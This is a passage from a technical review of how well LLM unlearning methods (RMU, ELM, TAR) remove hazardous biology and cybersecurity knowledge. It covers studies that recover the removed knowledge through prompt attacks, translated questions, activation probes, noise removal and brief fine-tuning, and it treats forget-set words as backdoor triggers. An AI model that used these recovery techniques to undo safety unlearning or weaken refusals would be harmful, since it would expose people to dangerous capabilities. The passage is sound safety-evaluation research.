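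This makes hidden formatting an unlikely explanation for RMU's low scores, but it doesn't show that RMU removed the knowledge. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports a test in which the prompt contained the correct answer. The standard RMU model never produced it, even when the prompt repeated the answer word for word. A model that can't use an answer in its prompt may also be unable to use one stored in its weights. So when a prompt test fails to recover knowledge from an RMU model, the knowledge may be gone, or the topic may have disrupted the model too much for it to say anything useful. Jang and colleagues describe RMU's result as robust knowledge removal, but a prompt test can't establish that.

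### The earlier tests by Doshi and Stickland

Many of these prompts come from *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, in which Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU is an older method that reverses ordinary training on the forget set. They tried to remove knowledge of biology as a whole as well as the WMDP material. For biology, they used Wikipedia articles as the forget set and ten MMLU subjects, such as anatomy and virology, as the test.

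Doshi and Stickland report that simple prompts raised accuracy by as much as 1,750%. The figure is correct but misleading, because it describes an LLMU model whose score on the cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the score expected from guessing. They count invalid answers as wrong, so the 1.0% mainly means that the model almost never answered with a letter.

How they selected models made such scores more likely. They looked for settings that brought accuracy on the removed topic below 20%, except for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B for WMDP, which they took from Li and colleagues. Accuracy below 20% is worse than guessing, so a model usually has to stop writing valid answer letters to reach it.

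Their published figures are enough to separate the effect of answer format from the effect of knowledge. The overall score divided by the accuracy on valid answers gives the share of valid answers, and each invalid answer can then be given 25% credit for guessing. The table shows the results for four of their cases, before and after the most effective prompt. All figures are in percent, and the last two columns include the credit for guessing.

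| Model and removed topic | Reported score | Valid answers | Correct when valid | Adjusted score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU, WMDP biology | 14.6 → 27.4 | 37 → 78 | 39.1 → 35.0 | 30.3 → 32.8 | 7 |
| Llama-3, RMU, all biology | 13.6 → 37.6 | 40 → 89 | 34.2 → 42.4 | 28.7 → 40.4 | 29 |
| Llama-3, LLMU, WMDP biology | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 | 26.7 → 43.2 | 37 |
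| Llama-3, LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 1.0 → 17.8 | 2 → 38 | 51.4 → 46.8 | 25.5 → 33.3 | 37 |

In the first case, the score almost doubled because the model answered with a letter twice as often. The prompt included five answered questions from another subject, which showed the model what format to use. Its accuracy on valid answers fell, and the adjusted score rose by only 2.5 points. Some of that gain is probably luck, since this was the best result from dozens of prompts. The effect of the format also explains why Jang and colleagues found that five examples didn't help against RMU once they allowed for format.

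The second case is harder to explain as formatting. When RMU was used to remove all of biology from Llama-3, the model gave more valid answers after five examples, and a larger share of them were right. Picking the best of many prompts may have added a few points, but probably not 12. RMU's resistance to prompts on WMDP therefore may not extend to a broad subject. On WMDP, the RMU version of Llama-3 got at most 35% of its valid answers right with any prompt. Doshi and Stickland treat results below 35% as too close to guessing to matter, and say they could not recover meaningful performance from this model.

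LLMU seems to have left more knowledge in place. On the unchanged WMDP biology questions, the LLMU version of Zephyr-7B got 68.9% of its valid answers right, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It gave valid answers to only about a quarter of the questions, so selection may have raised its score here too, but a model without the knowledge would be very unlikely to do so well on any large group of questions.

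Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach the model a filter that blocks answers on the unwanted topic. For RMU, their prompt tests support this only modestly, mainly in the broad biology case. Their fine-tuning results are stronger evidence.

### Questions in other languages

More recent work has tested whether unlearning in one language carries over to others. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested RMU and two other methods in 174 combinations of language and script. They first taught three small multilingual models a set of facts, mostly about fictitious authors, in one language. They then used the methods to remove the facts in that language and measured how probable the right answers remained in all the others.

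For each case, they also trained a comparison model that never saw the facts to be forgotten. They define removal as the fall in the answer's probability after unlearning, divided by the fall needed to match the comparison model. If the probability is 0.85 after the model learns a fact, 0.25 after unlearning and 0.05 in the comparison model, removal is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

| Method | Same language throughout | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language |
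|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| Gradient Difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% |

SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. A figure above 100% means the answer became less probable than in the comparison model. RMU did as well as the other methods in the original language but removed the least in other languages. When both question and answer changed language, it reached 90% removal in only 18% of the other languages. In the worst language for each model, about three quarters of the access remained on average. That language was most often Russian, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training data.

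This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' finding that translation barely helped against RMU, but the original models in that study may have had little biology knowledge to lose in the other languages. Skow and colleagues counted only languages in which the model could clearly use the facts before unlearning. They also measured the probability of a full answer, which can reveal partial knowledge that a four-option multiple-choice test misses. But their results don't show that translation would recover WMDP knowledge, because a fact that a small model has just learned by fine-tuning may behave differently from expert knowledge that a larger model learned during its original training.

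How well unlearning works can depend even on the script a question is written in. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in either the Latin alphabet or the usual Hindi script. Both RMU and SimNPO suppressed the answers much more when the test question used the same script as the training. In one example, the researchers used Latin-alphabet questions to unlearn a fictitious author's genre. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in that alphabet, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for one in Hindi script, so the model clearly still had the fact.

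Two other studies find related patterns, but they don't establish how RMU, TAR or ELM would behave. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that forgetting carries over better between languages that share a script or a family, and that it also depends on how much of each language the model saw in its original training. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports uneven transfer in three model families, and the results depended on which of two languages the unlearning used.

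In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared rewording questions with translating them. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about recent events in ten languages, then made it unlearn them in one language at a time, using six methods, none of them RMU, TAR or ELM. Rewording the questions changed scores on the forgotten facts by less than four points, usually downward. Asking in another language recovered more, and they conclude that forgetting across languages is incomplete.

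Their averages support this only weakly. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer's wording matches the right answer. The unlearned models averaged between 0.04 and 0.16 in other languages. A model that had never learned the facts scored 0.21, because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. But the averages hide failures in particular pairs of languages, which anyone who speaks the right language could find. After unlearning the facts in Bengali with one method, the model scored 0.52 when asked in English, though it scored only 0.01 in Bengali after unlearning them in English.

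A developer could put every language into the forget set, but this can make the model produce more gibberish. Skow and colleagues tried it with SimNPO on models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning only in English, the models fully revealed the forgotten fact in 55% of their answers across the six languages. Unlearning in all six cut this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish answers from 3% to 17%.

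## Probes and activation measurements

Prompt tests show only what a model answers. To see what happens before the answer, testers can train a probe on the activations at each layer or measure the length of the activation vectors.

### How a probe works

To probe one layer, a tester runs several hundred multiple-choice questions through the model and saves the layer's activation for each question, usually at the last token. The tester then trains a small classifier to predict the letter of the correct answer from the saved activations, without changing the model's weights. A *linear probe*, the usual kind, has one list of weights for each letter. For each letter, it multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then picks the letter with the highest total.

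Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (−1, 0) for C and (0, −1) for D. The totals are 2, 1, −2 and −1, so the probe predicts A. If the right answer is B, training shifts the weights to raise B's total for activations like this one.

The tester scores the probe on a separate set of questions and repeats the process for every layer. The separate questions are essential because a probe can match almost any list of answers to a few hundred training questions, even a random list. Zephyr-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a probe for four letters has more than 16,000 weights. Probing the original model also helps, because its early layers may not encode the answer yet either.

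A high probe score on new questions is good evidence that the model has computed the answer by that layer, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The activations contain only what the model computes for the current prompt. If a later layer stores a fact about a virus but receives an input that doesn't call it up, the fact never appears in the activations. Probes would then score about 25% at every layer, just as they would if the fact had been lost.

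This is a particular problem with RMU, which leaves most layers unchanged and pulls all activations on the topic toward one vector. A probe can't separate questions whose activations are nearly identical, so a low probe score at the target layer mainly confirms that the training moved the activations as intended.

### Near-chance scores for RMU and ELM

Li and colleagues trained four-way linear probes on their RMU models with half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, then tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance for every layer, subject and model size. The biology test half has about 637 questions, so a probe with chance accuracy would usually score between 21.6% and 28.4%. A score slightly above 25% at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the knowledge, especially when a tester has tried dozens of layers.

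Li and colleagues cautioned that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. This fits the evidence better than their conclusion that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

Gandikota and colleagues used the same set-up on Zephyr-7B to compare ELM, RMU and Representation Noising. Probes on the ELM and RMU models scored near chance at every layer, in both biology and cybersecurity. Probes found more knowledge in the Representation Noising model, mainly on cybersecurity. This model also answered 37.7% of the cybersecurity questions correctly on the ordinary test, compared with 29.7% of the biology questions. The probe results therefore matched the models' answers on the ordinary test and revealed little more.

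### How a changed prompt corrects the ELM result

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang and colleagues probed the original, RMU and ELM versions of Zephyr-7B, with and without the irrelevant filler text that had raised ELM's scores on written answers. With the filler, probes could again recover the right answers from the ELM model's activations, but they still recovered nothing useful from the RMU model's.

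This agrees with the written answers, which had already shown that the knowledge was still in the ELM model's weights. Gandikota and colleagues' probes correctly showed that the activations for plain questions did not reveal the answers, but this did not mean that ELM had removed the knowledge. (A probe can pick up a few facts from its own training questions, but that can't explain this result, because the model's written answers improved without any probe.)

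The probes also suggest that ELM stops the model from working out the answer, which makes sense for a method that trains adapters on layers 4 to 7. Jang and colleagues say that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output level. But if the model worked out the answer and withheld it only at the end, probes on the later layers should have detected it with plain questions too.

RMU's probe results are as ambiguous as its prompt-test results, because probes score near chance both when the knowledge is gone and when the topic disrupts the activations.

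### Activation norms and fluency

The *norm* of an activation vector is its length. It shows whether the vector is unusually large or small, but not what the vector represents. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) point in different directions but both have a norm of 5.

Gandikota and colleagues measured activation norms at each layer on forget-set text. ELM and RMU both produced abnormal norms in the early layers. The norms returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through all the later layers with RMU.

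The methods' training losses may explain the difference. Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, so an early disturbance reaches every later layer unless something cancels it. RMU computes its forget loss at one layer, and that loss doesn't limit the damage in later layers. ELM's losses depend on the final prediction, so training favours changes that the later layers can still turn into sensible probabilities.

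Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the disturbance in RMU's later layers makes its writing less fluent. Their perplexity figures for text on the removed topic support this on two of four models:

| Model | Original | RMU | ELM | Representation Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 24.8 | 10.9 | 25.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.5 | 29.9 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
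| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.6 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 3.5 |

The Llama-3 results are only weak evidence against the idea that abnormal activation norms explain RMU's gibberish, because RMU had left much of the knowledge in place there and may have disturbed the activations less. The Representation Noising results are stronger evidence, since that method barely changed the norms but had perplexity as high as RMU's on Zephyr-7B. Abnormal norms may well contribute, but a model can lose its fluency without them. ELM's training also includes a loss term for fluency, which may explain part of its advantage over RMU.

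Gandikota and colleagues also take ELM's normal activation norms in later layers as a sign of successful removal. But a model that kept its knowledge and learned to answer like a novice could have normal norms too. Given the results with filler text, this seems to describe ELM better.

### RMU as a trigger for noise

RMU trains the model to produce noise when it processes tokens from the forget set. Each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so one word about viruses can disrupt the text that follows. On this account, words tied to the topic trigger the noise, and the later layers may still hold the knowledge but can't use it while the noise is there.

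In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note based on a few days' work, Arditi (2024) reports that clearing the noise from the activations mostly restored coherent writing and recovered a significant part of the hazardous knowledge. Arditi therefore describes a shallow mechanism that adds noise to the activations and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible even after the noise is gone. RMU may have removed the knowledge that wasn't recovered, or the intervention may have failed to undo all of the disruption.

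Jang and colleagues also cite *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), in which Łucki, Wei and colleagues restored unlearned abilities by editing the model, including its activations.

Li and colleagues were concerned with models behind an API and did not test interventions on the activations, so they could not have seen this. API users cannot remove the noise inside the model, so it may still protect against them.

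### Forget-set words as a backdoor

Dang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on random perturbations, compare unlearning to a *backdoor attack*, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that a particular word or image sets off a chosen behaviour. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the tampered data, its words to the triggers, and the random target vector to the chosen behaviour, although the developer doesn't intend to build a backdoor. The retain loss is the defence because it trains the model to behave normally on everything else.

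To test this, Dang and colleagues took questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option in each with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. The new option was usually irrelevant to the question, so the change should not have made the questions harder. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the RMU model's accuracy by 19.0% relative to the original model. If the original scored 58%, the RMU model would score about 47%.

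Six methods that train on the model's outputs instead of its activations share RMU's weakness, losing between 27.8% and 58.4% of their score. The largest loss would take a score of 58% down to about 24%, which is no better than guessing.

This is good evidence that single words can set off the disruption. It doesn't show that the knowledge survives, since a model that had lost its knowledge of virology might also break down when a prompt names a virus. Dang and colleagues' claim that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it needs support from studies that recover the knowledge.

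### A remedy with random noise

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain loss. RMU normally pulls the activation h(t) on ordinary text toward h₀(t), the activation in the frozen copy. The remedy adds a small random vector δ to the frozen copy's activations at one layer. If this is the layer where RMU computes its loss, the result is:

**retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − (h₀(t) + δ)‖² over the tokens of the retain set**

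The change is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by a stray word from the forget set. It adds almost no computation and also works with other unlearning methods.

The table shows the relative loss of accuracy on the altered MMLU questions and the share of that loss the remedy recovered, both in percent. The last column can be calculated from the other two. Random Steering Vector is a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation instead of replacing it.

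| Method | Accuracy lost | Share recovered | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0 | 34.2 | 12.5 |
| Adaptive RMU | 30.2 | 81.7 | 5.5 |
| Random Steering Vector | 20.8 | 83.2 | 3.5 |

The remedy therefore recovered only about a third of the loss for standard RMU. For the six output-based methods, it recovered between 18.5% and 91.4%, averaging 51.7%. Scores on WMDP and the unaltered MMLU questions stayed about the same. On eight other benchmarks, covering truthfulness, common sense and other abilities, the RMU model's scores changed by at most 0.8 points.

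It isn't clear why the remedy works. Suppose one entry of an activation is 2 away from its target, and δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The squared error is then 1 or 9, which averages 5, compared with 4 without the noise. If the entry matches its target exactly, the average is 1, compared with 0. The noise adds 1 in both cases, so it doesn't change the average gradient. In the formula above, it can help only by making individual updates more random.

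The mathematical analysis in the paper takes a different route. It assumes that the finished model's activations on ordinary text are themselves noisy, and estimates the probability that the remedy cancels the effect of a forget-set word:

**probability ≈ ½ − (1/π) × arctan[√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + r)]**

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the forget-set word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the model's loss becomes when the word is present. When η equals ν and r is 1, the probability is about 35%. Quadrupling ν raises it to 42%, and no amount of noise can raise it above 50%. Dang and colleagues say this result shows that the remedy works with high probability, but the formula doesn't support that claim. In their experiments, more noise improved accuracy on the altered questions up to a point and then reduced it.

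Developers can also limit the problem by choosing a shorter target vector. Accuracy on the altered questions fell as the RMU target became longer, and later layers need longer targets, so Dang and colleagues favour unlearning at an early layer. But neither this choice nor the added noise removes more of the unwanted knowledge, and Dang and colleagues say that their remedy doesn't erase knowledge.

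### Side behaviours of the target vector

*Beyond Forgetting*, which replaces RMU's random vector with a meaningful one, uses probes to find such vectors. To get a vector for truthfulness, for example, the researchers train a probe to separate true answers from false ones and use its weights as the vector v. They then move forget-set activations toward:

**target = h₀(t) + c × v**

If the original activation is (4, 3), v is (0, 1) and c is 10, the target is (4, 13). The target is the original activation plus a large component in the chosen direction, v.

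The researchers used several such vectors to make models unlearn the WMDP material, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. The table gives the results in percent, along with those for a random vector used in the same way.

| Test | Model | Original | Random vector | Chosen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, one right option | Zephyr-7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
| Negative texts that the model labels positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
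| Harmless requests that the model refuses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Capital cities, with no instruction to name them | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 |
| School mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 |

In the first four cases, the chosen vector also lowered average WMDP accuracy to between 26% and 32%. In the last case, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 41.6% of the WMDP questions correctly, down from 64.4%, and its MMLU score fell by 13 points.

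These side behaviours appeared on prompts unrelated to biology or cybersecurity, so the redirection can change how a model responds in general, not only how it responds to text with trigger words. A developer could use it to make a model more truthful, but the researchers warn that someone could also use a related technique to weaken a model's refusals.

*Beyond Forgetting* describes the effects of a random vector as mostly marginal, but the vector cut Zephyr-7B's score on capital cities by more than half. In one run on Mistral-7B, the share of positive texts that the model labelled correctly fell from 89.8% to 6.1%, because 93.2% of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". The model's MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 51.3%, a drop that barely indicates such a specific failure.

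The paper also argues that a random vector is very unlikely to line up with a meaningful one, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. This holds when every direction is equally likely, but RMU draws each entry from between 0 and 1, so its vectors have no negative entries and all point in broadly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.75 (perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0). The argument therefore doesn't rule out a consistent side effect of standard RMU itself.

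The target must at least stay the same throughout training. With a fixed random vector, average WMDP accuracy on Zephyr-7B fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, and the cosine between the activations before and after unlearning was 0.11, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers drew a new random vector at every step, the updates worked against one another, so the cosine was 0.98 and accuracy fell only to 53.1%.

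*Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that redirecting activations may be "superficial masking" instead of true erasure. The large change in direction doesn't show which has occurred, because it measures what the model computes on the topic, not what its weights still store.

### What is missing for TAR

Neither the probes nor the norm measurements described above covered TAR. Jang and colleagues tested TAR's answers to changed prompts but reported probe results only for RMU and ELM.

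Near-chance probe scores on plain questions would not be very informative for TAR either. Its first stage pushes activations on the unwanted topic toward random vectors at every layer, so a tester should expect low scores whether or not the knowledge survives. Probing the same TAR model with several kinds of prompt, and again after fine-tuning on harmless text, would be more useful. If the answers reappeared in the activations, the weights must have kept the knowledge. The evidence that TAR suppresses knowledge comes from fine-tuning rather than from probes.

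## Tests that fine-tune the unlearned model

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of unlearning methods under fine-tuning. They applied eight methods, including RMU, TAR and ELM, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology papers as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They saved eight versions of each model at regular intervals during training, for a total of 64, and added the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released.

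### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Three were automated searches for a string of characters, one had another language model propose and revise additions to the prompt, and the researchers wrote the last by hand. Each attack had to find a single addition that worked for every question, because an addition tailored to one question might push the model toward a particular answer letter even if it did not know the answer.

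The other six attacks, which Che and colleagues call *model tampering*, changed the activations or the weights. Two disturbed the activations, one at the model's input and one at a later layer. Another deleted the least important weights. The remaining three fine-tuned the model. One trained a LoRA adapter on Wikipedia text, another trained an adapter on biology papers, and the third used full fine-tuning on biology papers.

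The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in percent, with the recovered share under the most successful attack of each type.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Recovered by prompt | Recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | – |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 18% | 70% |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 30% | 102% |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 2% | 19% |

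ELM removed the most knowledge as measured by the ordinary test, but tampering brought all of it back. RMU kept about 30% of its effect after tampering, and TAR kept about 80%. The tampered ELM model scored 71%, two percent above the original model, but this difference is not meaningful because the original model also reached 71% when tampered with. ELM's result is probably not due to poor tuning, since its lead author was on the team that ran the tests.

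The fine-tuning was brief. Che and colleagues say that all of it took 16 steps or fewer, although their list of attacks includes some of up to 50. TAR's developers typically used 500 steps in their tests. A single step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is very little training for teaching a model a subject, but the recovered share alone can't show whether the model regained old knowledge or learned something new.

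TAR's 19% is probably too low, even for brief attacks. The results table shows a rise of at most eight points, but Che and colleagues write that one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than ten points, which would make the share at least 24%. Longer attacks were far more successful, both in the TAR developers' tests and in the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues.

### What TAR's resistance cost

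The same models differed just as much in general ability. MMLU and AGIEval scores are percentages. Che and colleagues divide the MT-Bench grade by 10, so the lowest possible score is 0.10.

| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 41 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 59 | 42 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| ELM | 59 | 37 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| TAR | 54 | 31 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

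TAR's MT-Bench grade is close to the lowest possible. Che and colleagues also read some of the TAR models' output and found that they often struggled to write at all. Tamirisa and colleagues had not reported the fluency of their WMDP models, so their results did not show this problem.

The last column combines forgetting and general ability in one number:

**unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in utility) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)**

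**utility = ¼ × MMLU + ¼ × AGIEval + ½ × MT-Bench**

All scores in the formula run from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 if its WMDP accuracy drops to chance and its other scores don't drop, and the original model scores 0. MT-Bench gets half the weight because it is the only one of the three tests that measures fluency.

ELM reduced WMDP accuracy by 0.46 and utility by about 0.03, from 0.65 to 0.62. Dividing the difference, 0.43, by 0.45 gives a score of 0.95. TAR reduced WMDP accuracy by 0.42 but also reduced utility by 0.38, so the difference is 0.04 and the score is 0.09. The drop in MT-Bench accounts for 0.33 of TAR's 0.38 loss in utility.

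TAR's very low score depends heavily on the weight given to fluency. If MT-Bench were left out and MMLU and AGIEval each counted for half, TAR would score 0.71, ELM 0.92 and RMU 0.93. TAR would still come last of the eight methods, but by much less, and ELM would lose its lead over RMU.

The formula doesn't account for resistance to attack. TAR resisted tampering best and ELM worst, yet ELM has the second-highest score of the eight methods and TAR the lowest. If we replace each model's WMDP accuracy with its accuracy after the most effective tampering attack, RMU scores highest, at 0.16, and ELM and TAR both score −0.09. ELM scores poorly because the knowledge returns, and TAR because the model is damaged before any attack. Someone releasing open weights would gain little from any of these methods.

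Che and colleagues also used the unlearning score to choose which models to include in the tables. They reported the highest-scoring version for each method, which favours versions that stay fluent over versions that resist attack. They trained their own TAR models with 3,200 steps of simulated fine-tuning, while the released model had 48,000, and it is unclear from the results table which of these was tested. The TAR scores in the table are close to those that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for their own model.

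### Is TAR resistant only because it is broken?

Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable because the unlearned model's general ability is so poor. Their results for the other methods suggest that this judgment is too harsh. The table ranks all eight methods by how much of the accuracy lost in unlearning was recovered by tampering.

| Method | What training changed | Recovered by tampering | MT-Bench |
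|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Adapters | 102% | 0.76 |
| Gradient Difference | Adapters | 93% | 0.13 |
| Representation Rerouting | Adapters | 91% | 0.76 |
| Representation Noising | Weights directly | 88% | 0.71 |
| PullBack & proJect | Weights directly | 85% | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | Weights directly | 84% | 0.71 |
| RMU | Weights directly | 70% | 0.68 |
| TAR | Weights directly | 19% | 0.12 |

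Gradient Difference damaged the model's writing as badly as TAR did, yet a short round of fine-tuning recovered almost all of the lost biology knowledge. Damaging a model therefore doesn't necessarily make it resistant to fine-tuning, and TAR's simulated attacks must account for some of its advantage. Nobody has yet shown that simulated attacks can provide this resistance without damaging the model's writing.

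The three methods that trained adapters had the three highest recovered shares. This only weakly suggests that unlearning with adapters is easier to undo, because the gaps are small and the methods differ in many other ways. A plausible reason is that an adapter like ELM's changes a layer's output in a few directions, so an attacker may need only a small change to cancel it.

### Fine-tuning as a warning about unseen prompts

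Che and colleagues argue that developers should run fine-tuning tests even if users will only be able to prompt the model. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and fine-tuning may reveal knowledge that some untried prompt could bring out.

To check this, they treated the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that a developer has not yet seen, and compared them with the tampering attacks across all 65 models. Two patterns emerged:

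- Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, deleting weights and disturbing the activations all tended to work best on the models that were most vulnerable to prompts.
- The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks raised accuracy at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The first pattern helps rank models by vulnerability, and the second gives a cautious upper estimate of what a prompt could recover. Both patterns also held, though more weakly, for a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who built the models. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

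In an outside test, Jang and colleagues' filler text raised an ELM version of the same base model to 54.7%. The best of the five prompt attacks here reached only 38%, so a developer who relied on those five would have badly underestimated the risk. Fine-tuning reached 71%, which is high enough to account for the filler text result.

The upper estimate that fine-tuning gives for prompt attacks can be much too high. Fine-tuning reached 66% against Representation Rerouting, while the best prompt attack reached only 28%. The developer can't tell from these results whether a much better prompt attack exists or the model resists such attacks well.

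The evidence for this finding is also fairly narrow. All 65 models come from one original model, and most are successive versions of the same eight, so they are far from independent. The correlations give more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, so TAR's models hardly count, even though TAR is the only one of the eight methods that trains against simulated fine-tuning. The rule could fail for a method that resists fine-tuning better than it resists prompts, because a good fine-tuning result would then hide its weakness to prompts.

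Once Che and colleagues allowed for each model's WMDP score, most of the tampering attacks predicted little about results on the UK AI Security Institute's own biology evaluation. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text were exceptions, but they predicted the results only weakly. Che and colleagues also tried to jailbreak the refusal training of nine models. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on eight of them, but there was no clear correlation between the success of fine-tuning and that of the prompt attacks, and nine models are too few to expect one.

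### Recovery from loosely related text

Researchers already suspected in 2024 that fine-tuning could restore knowledge that the training text did not contain. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on general public information about a subject, after filtering out text that answered the test questions. (This is a different group from the one that introduced LoRA.)

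Most of their tests used older methods that train on the model's outputs. One of these is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. After gradient ascent, the model answered 24.7% of the WMDP questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on related general text raised this to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, while fine-tuning on meaningless text left it at 25.1%. In this case, the text had to be related to the subject for accuracy to recover, and disturbing the weights alone was not enough.

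Hu and colleagues also tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with the usual multiple-choice test. In a second test, the model wrote answers without seeing the options, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10.

| Zephyr-7B | Multiple choice (%) | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9 | 1.89 |
| After fine-tuning | 48.1 | 2.24 |
| After fine-tuning that targets the altered layer | 40.3 | 4.84 |

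Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 83% of what the model had lost on multiple choice but only 9% on written answers, where the model mostly repeated a single token. Either result alone would be misleading about whether fine-tuning had undone RMU. When the researchers used their knowledge of which layer RMU had altered, they recovered 45% on multiple choice and 73% on written answers. RMU's disruption of writing can therefore outlast its effect on multiple choice, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows which layer was altered.

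Hu and colleagues warn that unlearning with LoRA adapters makes a model especially easy to restore, which fits the ranking in Che and colleagues' results. Hu and colleagues' own scores support the warning less clearly. In their tests of gradient ascent, fine-tuning raised the average grade from 1.67 to 5.2 after unlearning with adapters, and from 1.27 to 6.2 after unlearning that updated all the weights.

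### Fine-tuning on the topic or on something else

People who fine-tune an open model usually have no interest in the removed topic, but they could bring the knowledge back by accident. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this separately from deliberate recovery. They applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the resulting models either on part of the biology forget set or on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging whether a film review is positive.

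Fine-tuning on the topic restored more knowledge overall than unrelated training did, but different methods resisted each kind best. Fan and colleagues sort the methods into three families. The table leaves out methods with a special defence against attacks.

| What the method does | Examples | Fine-tuning on the topic | Fine-tuning on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes predictions away from the original model's | Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO | More resistant | Less resistant |
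| Disturbs the activations | RMU, Representation Rerouting | Less resistant | More resistant |
| Trains a replacement answer | ELM, DPO | Less resistant | Mixed, with DPO the best |

SimNPO derives from NPO (negative preference optimization). DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal over the real answer. ELM fits awkwardly in the last family because its target is a novice's prediction rather than a refusal.

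Each family has exceptions to these tendencies, and part of the first family's resistance may come from damage to the model. After unlearning, NPO and RMU had almost the same WMDP scores, 28% and 27%, but NPO's MMLU score was 46%, compared with 60% for RMU and about 64% for the original model. NPO had therefore removed nearly half of the original model's lead over guessing on MMLU. On biology questions, the NPO model gave the four answer letters almost equal scores and ranked meaningless tokens far above them. Fan and colleagues suggest that this inability to write coherent text also explains why the first family resists prompt attacks.

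They therefore scored written answers as well as the most probable letter. A second model judged whether each written answer implied the correct one. They call this open question answering, but the prompt still showed the four options and two examples of how to answer. The test measures whether the model can state its choice, and is much easier than Hu and colleagues' test without options.

Methods with a special defence generally did better against both types of fine-tuning, except RMU with latent adversarial training, which did not consistently improve on plain RMU. Che and colleagues also found no improvement, as tampering recovered 84% of what the combined method had removed, compared with 70% for RMU alone. TAR was among the methods that did better, but it did markedly worse than RMU on open-ended tests of mathematics and following instructions.

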